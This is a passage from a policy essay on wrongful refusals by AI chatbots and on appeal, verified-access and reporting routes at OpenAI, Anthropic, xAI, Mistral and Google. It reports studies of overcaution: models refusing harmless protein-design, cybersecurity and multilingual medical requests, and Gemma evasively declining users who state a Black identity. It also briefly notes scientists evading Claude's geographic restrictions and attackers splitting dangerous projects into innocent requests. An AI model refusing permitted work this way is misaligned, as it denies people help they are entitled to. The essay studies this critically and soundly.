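Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6 per cent or less of the harmless requests. But a low rate can also mean that a model refuses too little. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse, and Mistral Large 3 refused them in only one of 75 attempts. Grok 4.20 refused them in all 75, so a model can be strict about clearly harmful requests and still help with ordinary research.

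Claude got worse between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The newer version refused more than twice as many harmless requests, and it could not improve on the most dangerous group because Opus 4.6 already refused every request in it. A developer might reply that skill in designing a harmless protein carries over to designing a dangerous one. If that were Anthropic's reason, the company would still need to explain why it accepted the risk in the previous version. The exact rates are dated, since Jordan was testing newer models by August.

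In a further 18 per cent of answers about ordinary human proteins, the model did part of the task and openly hedged about the rest. An answer that left something out without hedging would probably have been counted as full help. Tests of this kind therefore reveal little about silent refusals.

Cybersecurity shows a similar problem, though the best data come from older models, released in 2024. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 real prompts from a student competition in which teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 refused 12.2 per cent of the prompts, counting as refusals any generic advice that avoided the details. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about making a system harder to attack.

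When students said they had permission, models refused 21.8 per cent of their requests, compared with 11.6 per cent when students did not say so. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claim of permission from the first group of requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. The models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because attackers make them too. If newer models do the same, legitimate users could make a refusal more likely by explaining themselves.

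### Whether refusals depend on who is asking

There is less evidence on unequal refusals, and much of it concerns older or smaller models. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language from each model. GPT-4o refused 0.44 per cent overall, but 1.5 per cent in Swahili and 2 per cent in Zulu, so those two languages account for about 14 of its 16 refusals. The newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 per cent, and Gemini-3-Flash never refused. These lower rates are encouraging, but *HealMed* counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained no substantive information, so the figures leave out evasive answers that contained some.

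Smaller models did much worse in *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages. An early version of Mistral 7B refused 61.6 per cent of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused around 22 to 33 per cent in most languages, and Grok 3 and GPT-4o refused the fewest. Small open models are cheap to run, so local products may still use them long after the big developers have moved to newer models.

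Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the effects of stating an identity and of writing in a dialect. They asked two small open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user described himself as a Black, white or Singaporean man working in sales. In others, he did not describe himself, and the instruction was in African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English or standard American English.

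Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a man who said he was Black than one who said he was white, and 1.8 points less likely to refuse one who said he was Singaporean than one who said he was white. Haq and Saldías counted 1,743 refusals, of which only 38 were explicit. In the rest, Gemma evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, so most of the refusals do not appear to have been decisions about safety. Whatever the cause, the self-described Black man got worse service, receiving 630 of these evasions.

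Haq and Saldías also conclude that dialect gets users past a model's safeguards, but their counts support this only for Singaporean English. Gemma evaded 116 requests in African American Vernacular English, 95 in standard English with no self-description, and 16 in Singaporean English. For Black users, the self-description seems to have caused the extra evasions, and leaving it out removed most of them. The researchers also tested each dialect with a single reworded instruction that they had written themselves, so the results may not hold for how people really speak.

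### The argument for remedy

The Guiding Principles do not mention refusals, but they support an argument that some refusals call for remedy:

1. A refusal can impair someone's human rights, such as the rights to information, health, education and non-discrimination.
2. A company's responsibility to respect human rights covers omissions as well as actions.
3. Some refusals that impair rights do not pursue a legitimate aim by proportionate means.
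4. A developer that causes harm through such a refusal therefore owes remedy.

A refusal may impair the freedom to seek and receive information, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. People often need information to look after their health or to study, but they can usually find it elsewhere. For example, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarised the article on Lavender when Copilot would not. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, stopped helping him secure his own product. According to Cornelißen's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), the engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open model.

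This is a good objection for many refusals, because a ten-minute delay is an inconvenience, not a violation of anyone's rights. It is weaker when the user has no real alternative or no time. El Touny points out that Copilot may be the only assistant available in someone's organisation or country. Time mattered when hackers attacked the coding platform OpenCode for two days. According to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), relaying an Axios report, leading models at first helped the team investigate, but blocked requests once the team tried to upload code that might be malicious. OpenCode had to get special access from OpenAI to continue. The objection also fails for silent refusals, because a user who does not know her answer is incomplete will not look for another.

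**Does a private company owe anyone an answer?** A bookshop does not violate a customer's rights by failing to stock a book. Although the Principles cover omissions, they cannot mean that a company harms everyone it fails to help. The disagreement is partly about what to compare a refusal with. A refusal leaves nobody worse off than if the model did not exist, but it can leave someone much worse off than if they had received the service the developer offers everyone else.

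The second comparison is fairer when a developer has invited the public to rely on a general assistant for health, work and study. People arrange their lives around such a service and give up the alternatives. Discrimination is wrong under either comparison. A landlord does not have to let his flat, but if he does, he may not turn tenants away because they are Black. The objection therefore rules out a general duty to answer questions, but not a duty to avoid arbitrary or discriminatory refusals in a service open to all.

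The most serious objection to treating a refusal as wrongful is that caution often protects other people. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, relaying the *New York Times*, describes scientists who got around Claude's geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, partly to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic did not know whether they meant any harm, but it closed their accounts. Someone who does mean harm can split a dangerous project into dozens of innocent-looking requests. A developer that waited for proof would often act too late, and the victims of a released virus would also have rights.

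This gives the developer a legitimate aim, but not every refusal that serves it is justified. Proportionality also requires that the refusal reduce the danger, that no milder measure would work as well, and that the benefit outweigh the harm to innocent users. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) show how a developer might weigh these considerations. They criticise bans on whole topics, which obstruct defenders and can still fail when an attacker disguises a request or splits it up. They would instead assess the requested content's contribution to an attack, the level of risk, the technical complexity of the task, the benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users need the content.

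By these criteria, some refusals are clearly justified, but refusing three-quarters of ordinary protein design requests looks hard to justify. Grok's results suggest that a milder policy is technically possible. They do not prove that it would be equally safe, because the test used single prompts and could not detect a project spread over many. Anthropic may have evidence about such projects that outsiders lack, but if it uses that evidence to defend a refusal, it should be willing to show it to someone independent.

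A developer might claim the same freedom to choose what its model says that a newspaper has to choose what it prints, since a newspaper owes no remedy to people whose letters it declines. The developer could add that if every refusal entitled the user to a remedy, the safest course for developers would be to answer dangerous questions or keep their products out of difficult fields.

Developers should have plenty of room to decide what their products refuse. A homework app for children can openly decline to discuss weapons, and a company that builds on a model may reasonably set narrower limits than the developer did. Complaints about those limits should go to that company. But when a filter misapplies the rules and blocks a request the developer had chosen to allow, the refusal does not reflect the developer's choice. Remedy may consist of an explanation, a second look at the request, or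 a repair to the filter, and it does not force the developer to publish anything in particular.

The remedy also has limits. If a model refuses to help defend a company's servers and a hacker then breaks in, the hacker caused the break-in and the developer caused only the loss of help, unless the developer had good reason to foresee that the refusal would leave the company defenceless. A mistaken refusal to write a limerick is wrongful under the definition but harms nobody's human rights, so Principle 22 does not require a remedy. The user should still be able to complain, because the same fault may be blocking somebody with a more urgent request.

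### The definition applied to three people

A woman asks a chatbot how to get a court order against her violent husband, and whether she may secretly record his threats. A filter reacts to the words about violence and secret recording, and the chatbot refuses. If the developer's rules allow general legal information, the refusal is a mistake. If the rules forbid all legal questions to keep people from relying on bad advice, the aim is decent but the blanket rule is disproportionate, because the chatbot could instead give general information with a warning and the number of a legal aid service. The refusal is wrongful either way. She may also have few chances to look elsewhere if her husband checks her phone.

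The answer changes if she asks how to track her husband's phone to know when he is coming home. She may have an excellent reason, but a stalker could give the same one, and the model cannot tell her from a stalker. The refusal is justified even though it leaves her frightened. The chatbot should still say openly that it will not help with tracking, and offer safer ways to protect herself. If it gave her a few vague sentences about healthy relationships instead, she might conclude that nobody could help her.

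The engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Anthropic does not prohibit security research on "systems you own or operate". According to Cornelißen, it also says that reviewing code and fixing known flaws should work without special access. If the engineer's account is right, Claude's safeguards were stricter than Anthropic's own rules, and the refusal was wrongful. This is only one person's account, and he does not say which model he was using.

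The engineer also wants to know whether attackers could adapt published exploits to use against his servers. Anthropic directs people who need to validate exploits to its Cyber Verification Program, so a filter that blocks this request applies the rule correctly. The rule has a good aim, because a filter cannot determine who owns a server, and verification is milder than a ban. But he would have to show identification and let Anthropic retain his data, which might include details of his product's weaknesses. Cornelißen gives a target of two days for deciding an individual's application.

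For tests that people can plan, this seems a defensible requirement, provided that Anthropic protects the data. It is much harder to defend during an attack. Two days was as long as the whole attack on OpenCode. In an emergency, a developer could offer temporary access and check the details afterwards. A researcher who lost her service because no such access existed would have a reasonable complaint about the rule, even if the filter had worked as intended.

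A man in a country that punishes sex between men asks a chatbot where he can get an HIV test without risking arrest. If the chatbot refuses because the subject is illegal where he lives, it denies him information that could protect his health. Under Principle 23, companies should obey applicable laws but also look for ways to honour human rights when the two conflict. If no law requires the developer to block such an answer, the refusal is wrongful. If a law does, the developer should interpret the requirement as narrowly as it can and tell the man that it is withholding something.

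Many local laws raise no such conflict. Singapore bans e-cigarettes, and a chatbot may refuse to help a woman there get some through customs, even though people in London can buy them in a shop. The ban has a legitimate aim and does not obviously violate her rights, even if she thinks it foolish. The chatbot should still tell her what the ban covers and what the penalties are, because explaining a law is different from helping someone break it. But the developer would go too far if it avoided checking locations by making the chatbot refuse to discuss buying e-cigarettes with anyone, since people in London would then be denied an answer because of a law that does not apply to them.

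## How a user can contest a refusal

A user who thinks a refusal was wrong usually has no formal way to appeal it. She can ask again, press a feedback button or write to customer support. If she works in cybersecurity or biology, she may be able to apply for looser safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's appeals processes are for people whose accounts or shared content the company has acted against.

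### Appeals cover bans and warnings

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists the measures the company may take against content that breaks its rules. OpenAI can close or limit an account, warn the user, stop people from sharing something, block search results, restrict a customised version of ChatGPT or remove a forum post. Refusing a request is not on the list. A user who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal by email or through Support, and the company promises to reverse the measure if the appeal succeeds.

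OpenAI offers the appeal to people who have faced "enforcement action", and nothing it has written there suggests that it would reconsider a single answer. The list only gives examples, however, so a user could argue that a refusal belongs on it. Anthropic accepts appeals from users it has banned or warned, and from organisations it has put on hold for unusual activity, but its appeals page offers nothing to someone who only had a request refused.

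If Anthropic banned a woman for asking Claude about a court order against her violent husband, she could fill out an appeal form and the company's Safeguards team could investigate. If Claude only refused to answer, she would have nothing to appeal, because her account would still be in good standing.

This makes some sense, because a ban cuts a person off from everything, including their past work, until somebody lifts it, whereas after a refusal they can ask another question straight away. Appeals also have a longer history on social media, where the usual complainant is the person whose post or account the platform has penalised, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *User Appeals*. OpenAI added an appeal for suspended accounts to its terms in November 2023 (Bai, 2023, *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts*). But the difference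 between a refusal and a ban is smaller for a researcher whose subject a filter blocks every day.

Even people with a right of appeal get few details about what will happen. OpenAI asks a banned user to follow the link in its email or fill out a form, and says it will respond "as promptly as possible". Anthropic's form works only for people who can log in to the banned account, and the company warns that replies are taking longer than normal. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports being told that the account would be active again 24 to 72 hours after the appeal, and still waiting after 90 hours.

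On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts and restored access within about three hours, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notices. In *Account Deactivated*, a forum user, rvarella, reported being banned that same day and then having an appeal automatically rejected. OpenAI's support staff suggested appealing again, which rvarella said the system did not allow. The staff later replied that the appropriate team had reviewed the account, that the ban stood and that they could give no more information.

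That ban may have been correct, but rvarella claimed not to understand the accusation, which would make it hard to rebut. After more wrongful suspensions later that month, *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident* quoted a rejection in which OpenAI said it would "no longer consider additional requests". *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* reported that another user got the account back with an apology. These are users' own reports, and the apology may have followed a general repair rather than an appeal.

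### Asking again and reporting a mistake

The quickest response to a refusal is to ask again more clearly. Developers sometimes recommend this. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* recounts how Claude Code blocked a security researcher's request with a notice advising him to edit his last message or start a new session. This is good advice if the question was ambiguous. But Jordan found that some prompts get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next, so a successful second attempt does not show that the wording was at fault. The company may also learn nothing from a retry.

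Users have reason to worry about repeatedly retrying a refused request. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists attempts to get around safety filters as a ground for a warning. Someone who keeps rewording a blocked question in good faith cannot be sure that an automated system will distinguish this from an attempt to get around the filters.

Many chatbots also have a thumbs-down button, which takes a second to use, but the user is unlikely to get a reply. TSPA calls this a "disagreement report", which lets people flag a decision without suggesting that the company will re-examine it. Many such reports about the same subject could still reveal a bad filter.

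A user who wants an answer from the company has to find someone to contact. In *Just trying to help report errors*, Toddd describes how OpenAI's gpt-image-2 rejected an image request. The error message invited people who suspected a mistake to contact the help site and quote a request number, but Toddd found no form there. An OpenAI staff member explained that users could report a false positive (a harmless request blocked by a filter) by email or through the support chat in a corner of the help site, and agreed that the process was "definitely more confusing than it should be".

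The request number is a good idea because it lets the company find the exact decision. But the staff reply did not promise Toddd the image, an explanation or a date for a response. Ordinary refusals can be harder to report because the chatbot often apologises without giving the user a number to quote.

Anthropic offers something much closer to an appeal, but only to people it has approved for cybersecurity work. Anthropic (2026) told one of them by email that members can report a suspected false positive on a form and that a team "will review the specific block". Anthropic gave no deadline, and the offer does not cover work that the programme never allows, such as developing ransomware. OpenAI similarly tells its approved cybersecurity users to contact Support if a filter unexpectedly blocks a clearly defensive request.

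### Verified access for cybersecurity

Under verified access, the developer checks who the user is and what work she does, then relaxes some safeguards for her future requests. Unlike in an appeal, the developer does not decide whether the earlier refusal was right, though this may matter less to someone who needs to get on with her job.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had three levels of access in October 2026:

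| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised tests that imitate an attacker | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, reviewed in collaboration with the US government | None |

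Applicants can check their status online, and those who are rejected can reapply after seven days. Helton received a notice that his request had triggered restrictions on cyber content, with a link to an application form. He was approved within days.

In an earlier version of its page, Anthropic gave general reasons for turning organisations down, such as being unable to confirm who they are or worrying that a government could compel them to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An applicant who is refused cannot tell from these general reasons which one applied to her.

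The programme excludes people on Claude's free plan. Freelance testers cannot get Red Team Access as individuals, however well qualified. Applicants also need a government photo ID. People who use Claude through another company's product depend on that company to support the programme. In *Cyber blocks*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes applying to Anthropic and being sent back to Cursor, whose staff said they were still working on support and would offer it to large business customers first.

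OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is harder to predict. According to OpenAI, to qualify, an individual must be at least 18, live in a supported region, and have a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key. The company does not say how long approval takes. If an applicant fails the identity check and remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it.

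In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher claims to have passed the ID check run by Persona, an outside company, but still received a message that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. The message recommended contacting Support, which reportedly had no way to escalate the case.

OpenAI has also admitted an error in this programme. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from some individual users, apologised and asked them to apply again. It would judge them under its current rules and did not guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI may have been right to recheck people it had not verified properly, but a user who had done nothing wrong could lose access in the middle of a job, with no date for getting it back.

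### Verified access for biology

Individuals fare even worse if they want to use OpenAI's models for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to vetted organisations, and applicants must be authorised to apply on their organisation's behalf. The form gives no time frame and offers no appeal. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that have service agreements with OpenAI. In describing that program, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

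Some of those researchers have described their difficulties in a forum discussion, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. A virologist in Taiwan pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one. ChatGPT blocked the virologist's question about whether the acidity inside cells changes during a virus's life cycle, and the help centre's chatbot kept bringing up institutional accounts. Another researcher only wanted help proofreading a finished manuscript. Nobody has verified these reports, but they fit OpenAI's published conditions. When csernab complained of similar trouble in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, OpenAI's staff replied with a link to the application form.

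OpenAI has a reason to prefer institutions to individual scientists. It asks institutions for channels to report misconduct, controls against misuse by their staff and a named person to oversee access. A scientist working alone has no one to notice if she starts doing something dangerous. This is a strong reason to favor institutions when a request involves the most dangerous pathogens, but a weak one when the request is for proofreading.

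In the same discussion, a doctoral student in the United States suggested that OpenAI could verify individuals every year using background checks, proof of their field and published papers. The student conceded that background checks would be harder for colleagues abroad. OpenAI could accept other evidence from them and start with a modest level of access for individuals, as Anthropic does in cybersecurity. Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxes its biology safeguards for professionals.

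### Adults treated as minors

OpenAI estimates whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they are active. If it thinks someone is a minor, it moves them to a version for teenagers, which may limit graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. An adult novelist wrongly classified as a minor could lose ChatGPT's help with scenes it helped her write the week before.

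According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a user whose account is moved to the teenage version gets an email and a prompt to verify her age. Persona then checks a live selfie, a government ID or both. If it confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions, though this "may take a short time". She learns why her service changed and what she can do about it, which is more than most refused users get. But she can only contest her age, so the check doesn't help an actual 16-year-old whom the teenage version wrongly refuses.

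When OpenAI introduced the system in *Our approach to age prediction*, it promised that misclassified adults "will always have a fast, simple way" to restore full access. According to the help page, adults whom a new prediction has moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time, but for other users availability varies by account. For a while, a fault also showed the verification button to people who could not use it.

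Adults without an accepted ID may be unable to verify their age if the selfie check fails or if their country requires both an ID and a selfie. Others may not want to send a selfie to Persona, a company they have never heard of, even though Persona deletes it within seven days and OpenAI does not receive it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that many users were mainly annoyed at having to hand over more personal details because a chatbot had misjudged their age.

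### How accessible and predictable these routes are

| Route | Does a person review it? | Reasons and time frame | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again | No | None | The next answer |
| Feedback button | No promise | None | Perhaps the filter or a later model |
| OpenAI false-positive report | Support receives it; no promise of a second decision | None promised | Perhaps the filter |
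| Anthropic false-positive form, for approved cyber users | Yes, a team | No deadline | Perhaps the block; reports help refine the filter |
| Anthropic cyber access | In depth at the highest level; unspecified for the others | General reasons; two days, two weeks or no target | Future cyber requests |
| OpenAI cyber access | Unspecified | No details of failed checks; no time frame | Future cyber requests |
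| OpenAI biology access | Unspecified | None promised | Future biology requests |
| OpenAI age check | Persona checks; human review unspecified | The user learns of the age estimate; no fixed time | Teenage restrictions |
| OpenAI account appeal | A team | Reasons possible; no fixed time | The ban or warning |
| Anthropic account appeal | The Safeguards team | No fixed time | The ban, warning or hold |

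The existing routes are most accessible to people with money, documents and an employer. A security company can get its own level of access, while someone with a free account and an urgent question about her health has only a thumbs-down button and a support chat. She may just need a second look at an ordinary question, without verification or special access. An obvious improvement would be a link in every refusal, in the language of the conversation, that sends the company a request number and asks for a review.

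The form behind that link should also be short. TSPA notes that companies sometimes use complicated forms to reduce weak appeals, but complexity also discourages people who doubt that they can make a good case or that anyone will listen. No form helps with silent refusals, because users don't know there is anything to contest.

Anthropic's Defense Access is the most predictable route because applicants know the target, can check their status and know when they may try again, while users who report an ordinary false positive know none of this.

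### How many blocks are mistaken

Most of an accurate filter's blocks can still be mistaken if few of the requests it screens are harmful, so companies would need more than accuracy to defend these arrangements.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that users send 1,000,000 requests on sensitive subjects and 1,000 of them are harmful. The filter stops 95 per cent of the harmful requests and only 1 per cent of the rest:

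| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Allowed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |

Of the 10,940 blocks, 9,990 are mistaken, or 91 per cent. More generally, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful requests that the filter stops and *f* the share of harmless requests that it stops, then

mistaken share of blocks = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*].

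The answer depends heavily on *p*. If a tenth of the requests were harmful, only about 9 per cent of the blocks would be mistaken. Only the developer has the data to estimate the real figures, so outsiders cannot infer from this example that 91 per cent of blocks are wrong at OpenAI or anywhere else. The example does show that a filter's low error rate is not enough reason to treat a blocked user as a probable wrongdoer.

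"Mistaken" here means only that the request was harmless. Whether the refusal was wrongful also depends on the developer's rule and the reasons for it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model, Opus 5. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would delay the model by weeks or months.

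In August 2026 Anthropic replaced that filter and reported that about 85 per cent fewer biology requests went to the weaker model in its tests. If mistaken blocks in the illustration fell by as much, there would be about 1,500 instead of 9,990, but they would still make up 61 per cent of all blocks. Better filters therefore reduce the need for appeals but do not remove it.

### Whether a company could review so many appeals

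OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, from September 2026, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion. Suppose one in 1,000 of them appeals a refusal each week and each appeal takes a reviewer five minutes. Reviewing those 1.2 million appeals would take 100,000 hours a week, which would require 2,500 full-time staff working 40 hours each.

One in 1,000 is a guess, and the true rate could be much higher if appealing took a single click. Five minutes might be enough to review a blocked limerick, but probably not a question about virology in Mandarin. Reviewers would also have to read private conversations, some about illness or abuse. The woman who needed a court order might have given up or gone elsewhere by the time a reviewer reached her case.

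This calculation is a good argument against giving every refusal a full human review, but it does not justify having no review, because it treats all appeals as equally difficult and important. A company could settle most appeals in seconds and reserve its staff for a much smaller number.

### Whether appeals would help people probe the safeguards

The other main objection is that appeals could weaken security. Someone planning an attack could appeal to find out what a filter blocks, or invent a respectable job and persuade a tired reviewer to lift the block. Attackers may also learn more when a company gives more precise reasons for its refusals.

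TSPA reports that on social media, blatant wrongdoers seldom appeal, and most people who do appeal sincerely believe they are in the right. But a spammer can open another account instead of appealing, while a person who wants help with a weapon may have much more to gain from a successful appeal. Developers therefore cannot assume that wrongdoers won't appeal.

A company can control how much an appeal reveals about its filter. People can already learn something about the filter from which requests it blocks, and an appeal need not add much to that. The company could name the general rule and confirm or reverse the decision without disclosing the filter's scores or trigger words. It could limit repeated appeals from the same account and verify the user's identity before lifting a block in a dangerous field. An appeal also leaves a record that may help the company notice a suspicious pattern.

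A reviewer who wrongly allows a sex scene or a question about a common medicine will probably do limited damage, but one who wrongly allows instructions for making a pathogen more infectious could do enormous damage. In that field, a company can reasonably refuse to release an answer on appeal and still investigate whether its filter is blocking harmless requests such as proofreading.

### Appeals designed for different stakes

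*Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, would have let users overrule some filtering themselves. It addresses filters that score text for "toxicity", meaning rude or offensive language. These filters wrongly penalise African American English and terms for people's identities, and may block an answer to a question like "What is queer theory?"

The filter scored each answer from 0 to 1. The chatbot showed answers that scored below 0.35 and withheld those at 0.7 or above. For scores in between, it told the user which phrases had raised the score and asked whether she wanted to see the answer, then whether to filter similar answers in future.

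Thirty volunteers at Google DeepMind tried both this system and an ordinary filter with one fixed threshold, and 27 remained in the analysis. Participants asked to see the answer every time they were given the choice. This system intervened an average of 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 for the fixed threshold, and scored 66.8 out of 100 for usability, compared with 58.9. But participants found it hard to change the chatbot's answers using the mechanism. They also came from internal groups interested in responsible AI, and the researchers did not ask about their backgrounds, so the pilot could not show whether the system would benefit the people worst served by such filters.

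The idea works when the only person at risk is the one choosing to read the answer, such as an adult deciding how much swearing she tolerates. She cannot accept the risk of a virus on behalf of her neighbours, so when a refusal is meant to protect other people, the company has to make the second decision.

**Automatic second review** could come first. A different model should do this review, since the same filter would probably repeat its mistake. The model would read the whole conversation and the written rule, and decide within seconds whether the filter had misfired. In low-risk subjects it could release the answer at once. If it settled nine-tenths of the 1.2 million weekly appeals in the illustration, the number of reviewers needed would fall from 2,500 to 250.

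Letting software make the final decision on an appeal is risky. TSPA notes that appeals serve to catch other errors, so platforms often use automation only to sort cases, decide the least important ones and reject people who abuse the system. An AI developer could apply the same principle by giving the second model more freedom to reverse a refusal than to make it final.

Human review matters most when a mistake could seriously affect someone's health, safety, legal position or livelihood. The company could let users mark an appeal as urgent and say why. For an attack in progress or a medical question, a reply within hours would help much more than one in two weeks. Some users would exaggerate, but a reviewer can spot many weak claims quickly. A person should read the user's explanation, because Campbell and colleagues found that models refused students' requests more often when the students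 said they had permission. The most serious disputes may also need a reviewer outside the company.

People who never appeal need some protection too. A company could have trained staff judge a random sample of blocked requests. With 400 blocks from one filter, it could estimate the share that were mistaken to within about 5 percentage points, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At five minutes each, the review would take about 33 hours. The company should sample each language separately, since an average dominated by English could hide a filter that works badly in Zulu. It should also include weakened answers as well as open refusals, and remove personal details before anyone reads the requests and answers.

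Sampling can find a filter that breaks the rules, but it will not help much if reviewers consistently apply a bad rule. To challenge the rule itself, users need to be able to complain as a group. The researchers who objected to OpenAI's biology policy all had much the same grievance, that they could not apply as individuals. Reviewing their blocked prompts one by one would have been slow and might have upheld every refusal. A single complaint against the rule could ask OpenAI to justify excluding them or to create a way for them to apply.

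Anthropic's decision to change the rules for Fable 5's filter helped users with everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results, without their having to appeal. The company rewrote the filter's written principles, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the filter. Requests about professional virology and drug development still went to the weaker model, so researchers in those fields would have a narrower complaint to bring.

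A group complaint would need a published deadline and a reply that everyone affected could read. If the company changed the rule, it could also put a notice in each conversation where the old rule had blocked a request, telling the user that she can now ask again. TSPA observes that platforms rarely recheck old penalties after changing a policy, because there are too many of them, but a chatbot company could post these notices without rechecking anything.

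## How people harmed by an output can report it

OpenAI, xAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Google let people report harmful outputs, and some accept reports from people who have never used the model. Their procedures work best for content with a web address, such as a shared conversation or a picture posted online. They are much less useful to someone harmed by an answer in another person's private chat.

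### What happens to a report at five companies

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can report a harmful answer by pressing the thumbs-down button under it, selecting "Safety or Legal concern" and following the prompts. OpenAI has similar buttons for shared conversations, advertisements and GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build.

Someone without access to the conversation can report an output through OpenAI's *Report Content* web form. They give links to the content "where available" and explain what is wrong with it. If they think it is illegal, OpenAI asks for a detailed explanation and, if possible, the specific law, which few people could name without a lawyer. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to act on a report with too little information. The person should get a message confirming receipt. If OpenAI acts, it notifies the "content owner" but does not promise to tell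 the person who complained.

OpenAI's official contact point for users in the European Union is an AI chat window, and the company also gives a North American phone number. It asks people in the EU to write in English. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the company will translate a message in another language but answer it in English. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026.

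xAI makes firmer promises, but only about intimate images. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) covers real and AI-generated pictures and videos of identifiable people. A user opens the chat or image, taps the three dots beneath it, selects "Report Issue" and the category for intimate content, and briefly explains the problem. People without an account can use a separate web form. xAI promises to remove the content within 48 hours of a valid request and to tell the person the outcome.

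*How can I report harmful or illegal content?* describes a longer form used by Mistral, a French developer. People reporting content select a category such as violence, terrorism or sexual imagery, enter the full web address, describe the content and explain why it is illegal or breaks Mistral's rules. They then give their name and email address, choose their country and confirm that the information is true. The web address is compulsory, and so are the name and email address unless the report concerns child sexual abuse material. Mistral promises a prompt review without giving a time frame, and says it "may" tell them about any action it takes.

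Anyone who reports content through Mistral's form gives the company the right to use that content, including the prompt and the answer, to improve its services. The right applies worldwide and lasts as long as the law protects the content as intellectual property. Mistral gives the example of preventing its services from generating the same illegal content again, which is a good use of a report. But a woman reporting a sexual image of herself may want as few people as possible to see or keep it. Mistral could ask for this permission separately, so that she could report the image without letting the company use it for this purpose.

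Users and any "member of the public" can use a form to report an output that they believe breaks Anthropic's policies or local law, according to Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*. Shared conversations also have a report button. In an older help page, *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content*, Anthropic told people to use the thumbs-down button under a response, which nobody outside the conversation could press. The new form is an improvement, though Anthropic does not say whether or when it will reply.

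Google separates complaints about answers from complaints about pictures. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, signed-in users of its Gemini chatbot can rate an answer as bad, and users can also select "Report legal issue" beneath it. Feedback automatically includes the conversation, and Google may keep reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

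A person whose likeness appears in a picture or video made with the Gemini app can file a different complaint. Google requires her to be at least 18, sign in to a personal Google account and pass a selfie check to show she is the person pictured. She gives her full legal name and country and uploads a copy of the content. If Google's software determines that Google AI did not make it, she cannot submit the form. Otherwise she gets a confirmation but no further updates on the investigation.

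In response to this complaint, Google may restrict the account of whoever made the picture, but the woman depicted has to make a separate report to get the picture removed. The selfie check prevents people from complaining in someone else's name, but it means that a woman distressed by a fake picture of herself has to send Google a photo of her face.

| Procedure | Account needed? | Link or copy needed? | What it covers | What the reporter hears |
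|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web form | Not a stated requirement | Links "where available" | Illegal content and policy violations | Confirmation of receipt; no time frame |
| xAI intimate-image report | No | In the app, she starts from the content itself | Intimate images shared or made without consent | The outcome; removal within 48 hours |
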